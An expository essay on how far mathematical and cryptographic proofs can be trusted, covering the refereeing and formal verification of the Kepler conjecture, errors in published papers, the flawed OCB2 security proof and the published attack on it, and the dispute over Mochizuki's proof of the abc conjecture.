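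The proof came to about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of code and data. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count well over 50,000 lines of code for Hales's share of the calculations. Ferguson had a separate 137,000 lines, many of them copies of one another. The program for the 1990s proof of the four colour theorem had fewer than 3,000.

Much of the code was also hard to read. Hales and Ferguson had used shortcuts to finish the calculations on 1990s computers, and often left them unexplained. Interval arithmetic is reliable only if the computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and the code switched the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places. A wrong setting would affect every calculation until the next switch. Hales and Ferguson had each written their own programs for the inequalities and compared them to look for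 bugs.

### What the twelve referees checked

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, invited Hales to submit the proof. According to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004), the journal hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. It appointed twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led them, and they did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

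Rerunning the programs would not have shown whether they did what the proof needed, so the referees reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, studied the assumptions and logic behind the code, made consistency checks and ran some computer experiments. They also checked specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. They did not inspect all of the code, inputs and outputs. They gave only a "passing glance" to the Java program of more than 2,000 lines that listed the tame graphs.

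In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. The figure expressed their confidence after everything they tested had passed. It was not a measured rate, since nobody had a collection of similar proofs of which one in a hundred had failed. Such tests are good at exposing a mistake that runs through the whole proof, such as a wrong formula used in many calculations, but are much less likely to catch an isolated one. If one of the thousand inequalities were false, a referee who tested a hundred of them at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and one false inequality could break the proof.

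MacPherson told a Royal Society meeting in 2004 that the referees had failed to check the proof completely. Everything they looked at was as Hales had described it, but there was too much to look at. He had written to Hales that they would not be able to certify the proof in future either, because they had "run out of energy". MacPherson also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. The proof had arrived as separate papers, like lab reports, whose notation varied. He had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. Some of the remaining doubt therefore came from how they had written the proof, which they could have changed.

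The editors decided to publish the paper with a note warning that it may be impossible to review proofs of this type in full. They later dropped the note, and the *Annals* printed a shortened version of the proof in 2005. The full version appeared in 2006 in the less famous *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, with a foreword explaining that the nature of the proof made it hard for people to check every step reliably, a warning that anyone who read only the *Annals* would have missed.

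The *Annals* replaced the note with a general policy, which is still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against error, for example by using interval arithmetic, repeating calculations and writing code that an interested person can readily check. Hales and Ferguson had used interval arithmetic and repeated calculations, but their code was far from easy to check. Thomas compares the new policy to the way scientists treat experiments, which is close to what Tymoczko had argued about the four colour theorem in 1979.

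### The Flyspeck project

Hales was not satisfied with this outcome. In January 2003, while the paper was still waiting for publication, he announced a project to produce a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler" in order. The project took 20 work-years, as he had estimated. The main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and the final paper has 22 authors.

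Hales split the written mathematics into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each. He reran each proof before adding it to the project, so he did not have to rely on the contributors' skill. About ten people earned bounties. The team used the proof assistant HOL Light for everything except the list of tame graphs, which the Munich group had already checked in Isabelle.

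| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Approximate processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics | HOL Light | 5 hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | 15 hours |
| List of 18,762 tame graphs | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Over 23,000 nonlinear inequalities, after splitting | HOL Light | 5,000 hours |

The inequalities took so long because HOL Light proves each addition and multiplication as a small theorem instead of relying on the processor's own decimal arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote this part, sped it up by building large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light so the program could look up most results. The team checked the inequalities on Microsoft's cloud computers in July and August 2014. A second run at Radboud University in October, on different machines, gave identical results.

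The Flyspeck project announced its completion on 10 August 2014. Although the proof was machine-checked, the paper spent two years in review. Hales (2017) records in *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* received it in November 2014 and accepted it in December 2016. He reports that an anonymous referee reran every part of the verification, including the long calculation of the inequalities.

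### Errors in the text and in the code

The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The revision paper, published in 2010, lists those found by then in the original text. Most are minor, such as a constant printed as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, two conflicting definitions of one term, and some constants whose values were missing from the published version. One lemma, however, relied on a bound that Hales had not proved for that case, and he supplied a new argument.

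The most serious problem was in the main estimate, the hardest part of the written mathematics. Hales had simplified certain regions by sliding groups of balls until each region's boundary became a simple polygon. He had not considered that a sliding group might first hit a ball on the far side of another region. The original claim was true, but the published proof was incomplete, and Hales and colleagues needed about 13 pages to prove that such a collision never occurs.

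This gap was in the text, which Thomas had reported in 2004 as successfully checked. The Java program that the referees had barely looked at turned out to have produced a complete list of tame graphs, though almost half of the 5,128 entries were duplicates or not tame. The program had a bug in lines that the original calculation never ran, but the bug later caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. The referees' worry about the code was a poor guide to where the worst error was, though one proof is too few to show whether text or code goes wrong more often.

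Nobody has formally checked the 1998 proof itself. Hales revised it heavily for the project, and at one stage the new text reached nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way of dividing up space. Hales adopted it, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. He also rewrote all the inequalities and used hypermaps, as Gonthier had for the four colour theorem. Because of these changes, Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original proof and code are free of errors.

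In his retrospective, Hales is most critical of the work on tame graphs. He had designed the method for generating planar graphs around 1993, with no thought of verification, and the Munich group took its output as their definition of a planar graph. Their theorem would have been correct even if the method had missed some graphs, because those graphs would not have counted as planar. Hales therefore had to prove separately, in HOL Light, that the method misses no graphs. By then the program had gone from Java to ML to Isabelle to HOL Light, and he describes the job as very unpleasant. He now thinks it is a mistake to verify code that wasn't written with verification in mind.

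### Auditing a proof that the machine has accepted

Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, a 2017 post by the publisher of the formal proof, says that it "completely resolves" whether the proof is valid. The team itself was more careful, and listed what an auditor should still inspect. Mark Adams, one of its members, set out the reasons for doubt in Adams, *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*:

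- The files may not produce the theorem when someone else runs them.
- The formal statement, or a definition it depends on, may differ from what people take it to mean.
- Someone may have added an axiom that contradicts the others.
- The proof assistant may have a soundness bug. Adams notes that HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq have each had one in some earlier version.
- The program may display a formula in a misleading way.

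Adams wants an auditor to assume bad intent and ignore the team's reputation. A contributor paid by the lemma, or a manager with a deadline, has a reason to exploit a flaw.

The formal statement is short. It represents a packing by the centres of its balls, which have radius 1, and requires any two different centres to be at least 2 apart. It then states that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number N of centres inside a sphere of radius r satisfies

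N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius 1 takes up 1/r³ of a sphere of radius r, so dividing by r³ gives an upper bound on density of π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls that stick out through the surface of the sphere, and it tends to zero as r grows. An auditor has to notice that c may depend on the packing but not on r. If the statement were "for every r there is a number c", it would be trivially true of every packing, because a large enough c could be chosen for each r. The two versions differ only in word order, and HOL Light would accept a proof of either.

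To guard against a soundness bug, Adams recorded the roughly 1.3 billion basic logical steps of the main proof and replayed them in HOL Zero, a proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy. Hales and colleagues write that the replay effectively removes any risk of error in the proof, but this is true only of the written mathematics, because the replayed theorem assumes the results of all three computer calculations. Adams had also co-authored the formal proof and managed the Hanoi group, so the people involved were less independent than the software. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) asked Lean users how to repeat this kind of audit and pointed out that the software might overlap too, since both checkers could rely on the same arithmetic library.

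Most of the remaining risk is where the team joined separate pieces of work. They spread the inequalities over about 600 sessions of HOL Light, which does not let a theorem pass from one session to another without its proof. They therefore built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if its digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it, so a theorem that relied on a slightly different definition would not match. An auditor has to check this modified program as well, because the ordinary kernel no longer checks every step.

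The connection between Isabelle and HOL Light has no such safeguard. Hales translated the statement about tame graphs by hand, and HOL Light assumes the translated version. If he had left out one of the conditions for being tame, HOL Light would assume that the list covered graphs that the Isabelle proof didn't cover, and one of those might belong to a denser packing. Each proof assistant would still accept its own part. Copying a definition requires no new mathematics, and both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file, so an auditor could compare the two versions directly. But the team considered this translation their greatest vulnerability in 2015, and Hales still called it the "weakest link" in 2022. Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison made a second translation with more automation in 2018, and Solovyev estimated that HOL Light could use it to check the list itself in about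 3,000 hours. When Hales wrote in 2022, someone still needed to check that the two translations agreed.

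## Published proofs that were wrong

Twelve referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture and still missed a serious gap. Most published proofs get far less attention, and few are later checked by computer. Little data exists on how often referees miss errors, but several well-documented cases show how long an error can last and what harm it can do.

### How often refereed proofs fail

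Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, counted the errors reported by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist and unusually careful reader who reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport defined an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, which excludes misprints. Bergman's 84 reviews reported errors in 28 papers, a third of the total. In 11 of these a result was wrong, and in the other 17 the reviews faulted only the proof. Two of the theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

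The sample is small and covers only ring theory. Even if Lamport had drawn the 84 papers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Deciding what an author believed is also a matter of judgement. Lamport is reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times. However, he could not decide about one review the second time, and he classed it as error-free to make the totals agree. The exact match is therefore not independent evidence, though one paper hardly changes the rate.

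For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and explained that the figure also included papers with incorrect proofs. Thirteen per cent of the papers had a wrong result. Someone who only uses theorems would care mostly about this lower figure.

AI systems can examine many more papers than Bergman could. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, had one review papers on the preprint server arXiv, and reports error rates from 3.6 per cent in geometric topology to 13.6 per cent in history and overview. Preprints may not have been refereed, and the verdicts are the system's own. The system found fault with seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of these cases it judged its own answer to be wrong too. In one case it said the gaps in the sequence 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on were unbounded,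 although no gap is larger than 2. The paper also gives conflicting error rates for category theory, 0 per cent in one place and 6.1 per cent in another. The number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, but the table of results adds up to about 49,000. A checker this unreliable can miss real errors and report false ones, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

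Counting published corrections underestimates the number of errors in published papers, because authors correct many errors elsewhere or not at all. Joseph Grcar counted such corrections in 2013 and, according to Lamport, acknowledged that authors report few errors that way. Aaronson listed four errors from his published papers in one blog post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, because this was easier than writing separate errata for journals and reached more readers. His students and colleagues had found the errors, none of which affected a paper's main message.

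Other errors are never reported, even on a blog. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) complains that authors and editors were unenthusiastic about considering flaws, and quotes a correspondent who wanted to stay friends with everyone involved. This is one side of a dispute, but a correction embarrasses the author and brings little reward to whoever found the error. Some errors go unrecorded because nobody has looked for them. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) includes mistakes by highly regarded mathematicians and considers how software such as Maple or Sage might have exposed some of the errors earlier.

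### A false theorem and a missing mistake

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a theorem connecting shapes with algebra. Topologists often ignore a shape's size and curvature and study the paths in it, the ways of deforming one path into another, the ways of deforming those deformations, and so on. This information is called the shape's homotopy type. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure with the same layers. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed that homotopy types and ∞-groupoids carry the same information.

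In an actual shape, rules such as (ab)c = a(bc) hold only up to a further deformation, and these deformations are laborious to track. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a strict version, in which the rules hold exactly, can describe every homotopy type. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) observes that there would be little point in the laborious version if this were true.

Seven years later, Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that strict structures cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. Take two deformations, a and b, that each begin and end with the path that stays at a single point. A mathematician can combine them one after the other, written a · b, or side by side, written a ⋆ b. In a strict structure these operations obey the rule

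(a ⋆ b) · (c ⋆ d) = (a · c) ⋆ (b · d).

Let e be the deformation that changes nothing. Then

a · b = (a ⋆ e) · (e ⋆ b) = (a · e) ⋆ (e · b) = a ⋆ b,

a · b = (e ⋆ a) · (b ⋆ e) = (e · b) ⋆ (a · e) = b ⋆ a.

The order of a and b therefore makes no difference. On a sphere one can also exchange a and b, but only by moving them around each other, and this movement is a deformation that belongs in the next layer. A strict structure has an exact equation in place of the deformation, so it loses that part of the description.

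Mathematicians already knew that strict structures had this weakness. Kapranov and Voevodsky had used a new method of turning the structures into shapes, so Simpson wrote the argument to cover any reasonable method, including theirs.

Simpson's counterexample did not persuade Voevodsky and Kapranov. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalls that they had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Simpson could not point to the faulty step in their proof, so the mistake might have been in either paper. (Critics of the disputed proof of the abc conjecture, by contrast, have a faulty step but no counterexample.) *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, written seven years after Simpson's paper, still reports only that one of the two papers must contain an error.

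Voevodsky also blames reputation, since he and Kapranov were both well known by 1998. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers did not use the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov. An outsider who searched the journals for a retraction or a public dispute would have missed this doubt, and would have learned more by asking specialists whether they would build on the theorem.

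Mathematicians took more than 25 years to pinpoint mistakes in the proof. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) explains that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated pasting diagrams, which show how to join pieces from many layers, can become. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that the theorem is false and that the error is probably in the proof of Lemma 3.4. Simpson thought that Kapranov and Voevodsky's methods might still prove a similar statement, in which combining deformations obeys exact rules but combining a deformation with e leaves it only approximately unchanged. The calculation above would then fail, because it uses e at every step.

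### What Voevodsky concluded

By 2013, Voevodsky had already been frightened by another of his own mistakes. In 1992 and 1993 he had written a paper that became a foundation for motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong and could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every application. A corrected argument appeared in 2006, but the wrong lemma is still in a book printed in 2000.

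Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. An author's good reputation is evidence that a proof is right, but it also makes others less likely to check the proof and find any errors. Seminars can miss errors too, because members who want to use a result may read its proof to learn the method rather than to check each step, as Deligne did. An outsider who hears that many experts have read a proof should ask whether they read it to check it.

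Voevodsky decided that computers should verify mathematical reasoning. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant but could not find one, and he recalled that computer verification was "almost a forbidden subject" among mathematicians. He then developed new foundations for mathematics meant to suit such programs, and by 2014 he was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant. SciLogs' *Voevodsky’s Mathematical Revolution* reports that he expected machine checking to let people collaborate without having to trust one another's work. He described his mistakes in a talk promoting the new foundations, so he had a reason to dwell on the old system's failings, but the mistakes themselves are not in doubt and admitting them did not obviously benefit him.

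### Gaps that mathematicians repaired

Voevodsky's lemma was false, but the results that depended on it survived. An earlier proof in the same field also had to be replaced. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. The new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with thirty pages of complex argument, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

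The classification of finite simple groups had a much larger gap. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from simple ones, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists every finite simple group: several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which spans hundreds of papers. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was complete.

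The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was missing one part. The case of "quasithin" groups, a class of relatively small groups that needs its own argument, depended on a typescript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason never finished or published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a new proof of this case, about 1,200 pages long, in 2004. They found no groups missing from the list. Other mathematicians had used the theorem for some twenty years despite the gap, and because the theorem was right, they did not have to withdraw their results. Someone who knew no group theory could have found the gap by asking where each part of the proof had been published.

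### OCB2, a standard encryption method with a proof of security

Mistakes in pure mathematics mostly affect other mathematicians, but engineers build products that rely on proofs published by cryptographers. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method of authenticated encryption, with a proof that it was secure. Authenticated encryption keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect any change to it.

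The international standard *Information technology — Security techniques — Authenticated encryption* (ISO/IEC, 2009) lists OCB2 as the first of its six methods and says it "possesses a proof of security" if the underlying cipher has certain ideal properties. The foreword says a standard needs the approval of at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote, but does not mention anyone checking the proofs.

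The underlying cipher is a block cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble one block of data at a time, typically 128 bits. Rogaway's proof was a reduction, an argument that anyone who could break OCB2 could also break the block cipher. By this argument, if the cipher is sound, an attacker can succeed only by luck, with a probability of roughly σ²/2ⁿ, where σ is the number of blocks processed and n is the number of bits in a block. For a trillion blocks of 128 bits, or 16 terabytes, the chance is about one in 340 trillion, ignoring a small constant factor.

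OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask. For most blocks it applies the mask before and after the cipher, but for the last block only before. Rogaway's proof had two parts. He showed that the masked cipher is as good as an ideal one, provided that its users follow certain rules for combining masks with the cipher, and that OCB2 would be secure if it were built from an ideal cipher.

The proof for OCB2 relied on a guarantee about the masked cipher, but an attacker can make the recipient break the rules on which that guarantee depends. If the attacker cuts a two-block message down to one block, the recipient treats the first block as the last and applies its mask once, although the sender applied the same mask twice. The guarantee then no longer holds, so the conclusion about OCB2 does not follow. Hales's team had worried about the same kind of weakness, a faulty connection between two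 pieces of work that are each correct.

In October 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu, who worked at the Japanese company NEC, published *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, which described an attack on the method. They had been rereading its security proof for educational purposes when they noticed what looked like a small flaw. At first they tried to repair it, because they believed the method was secure.

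Their simplest attack needs only one message from the sender. The symbol ⊕ means combining two blocks bit by bit so that a block combined with itself cancels out. E is the cipher with its secret key, and L is a secret block that depends on the message's serial number. The masks are multiples of L, in an arithmetic where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. W is the public block that encodes the length of a full block.

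The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks: W, followed by any full block M that the attacker knows. The sender transmits

C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ W) and C₂ = M ⊕ P, where P = E(4L ⊕ W).

The attacker knows M and C₂, and combining them gives P. The attacker then sends the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ W under the same serial number. A message also needs a tag, a check value that should be impossible to produce without the key, and the attacker uses P. The recipient does the following:

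- Because the block is now the last one, the recipient decrypts it by combining it with E(2L ⊕ W). This leaves 2L ⊕ W.
- The recipient computes the tag that this message should have, which is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ W). Since 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, this equals E(4L ⊕ W), which is P.

The tags match, and the recipient accepts a message that the sender never wrote. The attacker does this without learning the key or doing any heavy computing. The attack works every time with any block cipher, however strong, so the true chance of a forgery was 100% rather than one in 340 trillion.

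With more messages, an attacker can forge any text they choose. Inoue and Minematsu thought at first that OCB2 still kept messages secret, but other cryptographers disproved this within weeks. Bertram Poettering found a weakness, and *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) used it to recover the contents of messages. The attacker must be able to submit messages for encryption and decryption, not just listen. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines these findings and shows how to repair the method. One simple repair is to apply the mask to the last block both before and after the cipher. The attacks do not work on OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2.

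The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years even though OCB2 was well known. Cryptographers had found attacks that succeeded about as often as the proof allowed, which seemed to confirm its figures. Many designers had also borrowed the proof's strategy for their own ciphers. De Millo and colleagues had argued in 1979 that this kind of reuse exposes false theorems, but here it caused no contradiction because the other designs did not misuse the masks in the same way. Ordinary traffic would not have revealed the flaw either, since honest senders do not produce the altered messages.

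On 7 January 2019, ten weeks after the first paper on the attacks, the standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019) stated that OCB 2.0 should no longer be used and that it was being removed from the standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Authenticated encryption* (2020) dropped it and kept the other five methods. The introduction to the new edition repeats the old edition's description of proofs of security as "rigorous arguments supporting their soundness" and does not mention how the OCB2 proof failed.

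Software can keep using a method after it has been removed from a standard. Code hosted by Stormux and written after the attacks still encrypts with OCB2, and is meant to stay safe by not sending any packet that an attacker could exploit.

### When a wrong proof does harm

The original proof for RSA-OAEP was also wrong, but the scheme's users were luckier because a later proof covered what the first had missed. RSA is a widely used public-key cipher, and OAEP scrambles a message with random data before RSA encrypts it. Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994 with a security proof. Cryptographers believed the proof covered attackers who, after seeing the encrypted message they want to read, can have other messages decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it did not, and that no proof of the usual kind could cover such attackers for every cipher OAEP might be combined with. In the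 same year, Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that OAEP does resist these attackers when the cipher is RSA.

The new proof uses a special property of RSA and gives a weaker numerical guarantee, so a cautious user would need longer keys for the same proven level of security. But nobody had to replace the method. Although the original proof had been wrong for seven years, its claim was true in the case people cared about.

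XCB, a method of encrypting stored data, falls between RSA-OAEP and OCB2 in how much of its security survived the error in its proof. According to *Security of XCB and HCTR* (2023), XCB's designers proposed it in 2004 without a proof. In 2007 they published a modified version with a proof, saying the changes made it faster and easier to analyse. Later researchers found that proof largely wrong. The modified version is insecure for any message whose length is not a whole number of blocks. It is secure for other messages, but the researchers had to correct the numerical guarantee. They also found a proof for the original version, which turned out to be the better of the two.

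For a user, the most important questions are whether the claim is true and how much depends on it. Kempe's proof was wrong, but four colours are enough for any map, so a mapmaker in the 1880s who believed him would have lost nothing. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false, but other researchers had avoided it, so the damage was limited. The claim about OCB2 was false, and people relied on it. In Bergman's reviews, 11 of the 28 papers with errors had a wrong result, so a faulty proof in ring theory quite often means that the claim is false too. There is no reason to expect the same proportion in cryptography.

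The user usually cannot tell in advance which kind of error a proof might contain, but can find out how much would be lost if the claim were false and whether a replacement is available. OCB2 had a replacement, OCB3. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018), who called the story "terrifying", pointed out that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years. Anyone who had followed that advice was already safe when the attack appeared.

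A false security claim carries a further risk because an attacker can search for the one case where it fails. Someone who finds an error in a cipher may gain more by keeping it secret than by publishing it, unlike someone who finds an error in a theorem. Inoue and Minematsu published the error they found, but nobody can be sure they were the first to find it.

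## The abc conjecture, a published proof that leading experts reject

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory. Unlike the referees of the Kepler proof, who admitted that they could not certify it, Mochizuki's referees approved his proof, and a journal published it in 2021. Most specialists still do not accept it, so an outsider who cannot follow the argument has to decide which experts to believe.

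Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the conjecture in 1985. It is about whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c, each taken once. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But d can be smaller if the numbers are built from high powers of small primes. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture limits how often this happens. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, for every ε greater than zero there are only finitely many cases in which

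c > d^(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.4, the right-hand side for 3 + 125 = 128 is about 117, so this sum is one of the exceptions. Raising ε to 0.5 makes the right-hand side about 164, and the sum is no longer an exception. Without ε the conjecture would be false, because 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ would be an exception for every positive whole number n. The middle number is divisible by 8, so the product of its distinct primes is at most a quarter of it. Including the prime 3, which comes from 9ⁿ, makes d at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1, which is less than c.

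Many other results would follow from the conjecture. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 6 and the numbers have no common factor. Then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so c = zⁿ is greater than d². Every such solution is therefore an exception for ε = 1, and if the conjecture is true, there are only finitely many. Andrew Wiles had already proved by other means in the 1990s that there are none.

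### From four papers to a journal

Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, on his website in August 2012. They set out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and drew on 17 of his earlier papers. Few people could read them. That November, the mathematician O'Neil argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that whoever claims to have one is responsible for convincing them.

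Some mathematicians tried to understand Mochizuki's theory, IUT. Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist, visited Mochizuki in December 2014 and later wrote a sympathetic essay about the theory (Fesenko 2016, *Fukugen*). In 2015 many specialists with no previous exposure to IUT met in Oxford and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers to one another. Kiran Kedlaya, who studies related parts of number theory, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop was enlightening but did not lead to a breakthrough.

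In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They left unconvinced and wrote a ten-page manuscript called *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture*. They objected to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, a result that the proof of abc depends on. In April 2020 RIMS announced that its own journal, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, where Mochizuki was chief editor, had accepted the papers. The papers, which still included Corollary 3.12, came out in March 2021 and filled more than 700 pages.

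Disputes over proofs rarely last this long. A commenter signing as DL on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025) had pointed out eight to ten errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors usually argued for a day or two, agreed there was a gap, and then spent a couple of months trying to fix it.

### The disputed step

*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the argument, in which each number x in one copy of the whole numbers is matched with its power xᴺ in another copy. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is correct, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is not.

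Now measure the size of a number by its logarithm, so that raising it to the power N multiplies its size by N. Theorem 3.11 describes a procedure that uses only what the two copies share. It produces a kind of common container in which both can be described, with some blurring. In Corollary 3.12 Mochizuki compares sizes inside this container. He concludes that a certain size h hardly changes when it is multiplied by N:

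N·h ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E/(N − 1),

where E is the error that the blurring allows. If N is 10 and E is 18, h can be at most 2. In the full theory h belongs to an elliptic curve (a curve given by a cubic equation) made from a, b and c. The error depends mainly on the primes that divide them, so a limit on h becomes a limit on c in terms of d.

The matching was designed to multiply sizes by N, and Scholze and Stix found no reason why the procedure would undo this. Sizes can be compared only on a common scale, so IUT's many copies of the number line have to be matched with one another. When Scholze and Stix followed these matches around a loop, they returned to the number line they started from with every length multiplied by some factor. This is like changing pounds into yen and back, without fees, and ending up with several times the original sum, which means that at least one of the exchange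 rates is wrong. Allowing for the factor removes the mismatch, but the factor is about as large as the effect the proof needs. In the simplified picture, this leaves something like h ≤ h + E, which is true however large h is.

Scholze and Stix reached this result by treating copies of the same object as identical. Mochizuki replied that his theory depends on keeping the copies distinct and that his critics had refuted a different theory of their own. He agrees that the contradiction appears if everything takes place in a single copy. This kind of reply is legitimate, because a working argument can fail when a simplification removes something it needs.

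Mochizuki still has to show what the separate copies contribute at this step. David Roberts, a mathematician who has written about the dispute, compares Mochizuki's labels to two people insisting on putting their names on their own copies of the complex numbers. James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share the critics' concerns. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, Boyd compares the labels to running the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers so that no error message appears. Mochizuki answered Boyd with a long list of alleged misunderstandings in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025).

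### Two attempts to write the theory in Lean

In March 2026 the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan announced a project called LANA (Lean for Anabelian Geometry), which had been running in secret since 2023. It aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the field IUT comes from, and to check IUT itself. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, and the other core members are Kedlaya, Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and Yuichiro Hoshi. The project has links to both sides, since Commelin and Topaz previously led the team that checked a theorem of Scholze's in Lean, and Hoshi is a colleague of Mochizuki's at RIMS.

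Hoshi's job was to explain the theory to the others, especially how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. After more than a year of discussions, with meetings in four countries, Hoshi reported that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" at that step. Topaz said that the team could describe the problem precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it.

LANA's interim report in July 2026 identified two things that Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). One is why two calculations of the same size must agree, which Mochizuki treats as a tautology. The other is how one of several possible outputs of the procedure is identified with the input data. The project suspended judgement on whether this is a gap in the proof or in its members' understanding.

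LANA's members accept part of the 2018 objection. A reader of Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026) quotes passages in which they agree that the loop of scales is inconsistent and that repairing it would ruin the proof. But as they understand Mochizuki, the proof compares sizes on one side of the matching and never goes around that loop. It depends instead on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but for which they have no proof. Kedlaya likewise thinks the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication. Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, sees little difference between LANA's objection and the earlier one. He thinks LANA found the gap where Scholze and Stix had said it was, and that the journal therefore published an incomplete proof and its refereeing failed.

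The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to repair the proof, because the proof might be completed if the condition is true. It matters less to someone who wants to use the result, because abc remains unproved while the argument is missing, even if nobody has shown that the argument cannot exist.

Mochizuki has his own Lean project, and Hoshi works on that too. By April 2026 it was early in the first of five stages. The group had written what Mochizuki calls skeletal code for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12 and was working on the parts before it. He maintains that the logic is simple and that Lean's main use here is to communicate it. By his account, people find it insulting or incredible to be told that the logic is simple, and when told they must study the papers in detail, they won't spend years doing so without some confidence that the theory is right. A program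 that confirms the logic in a fraction of a second might break this deadlock.

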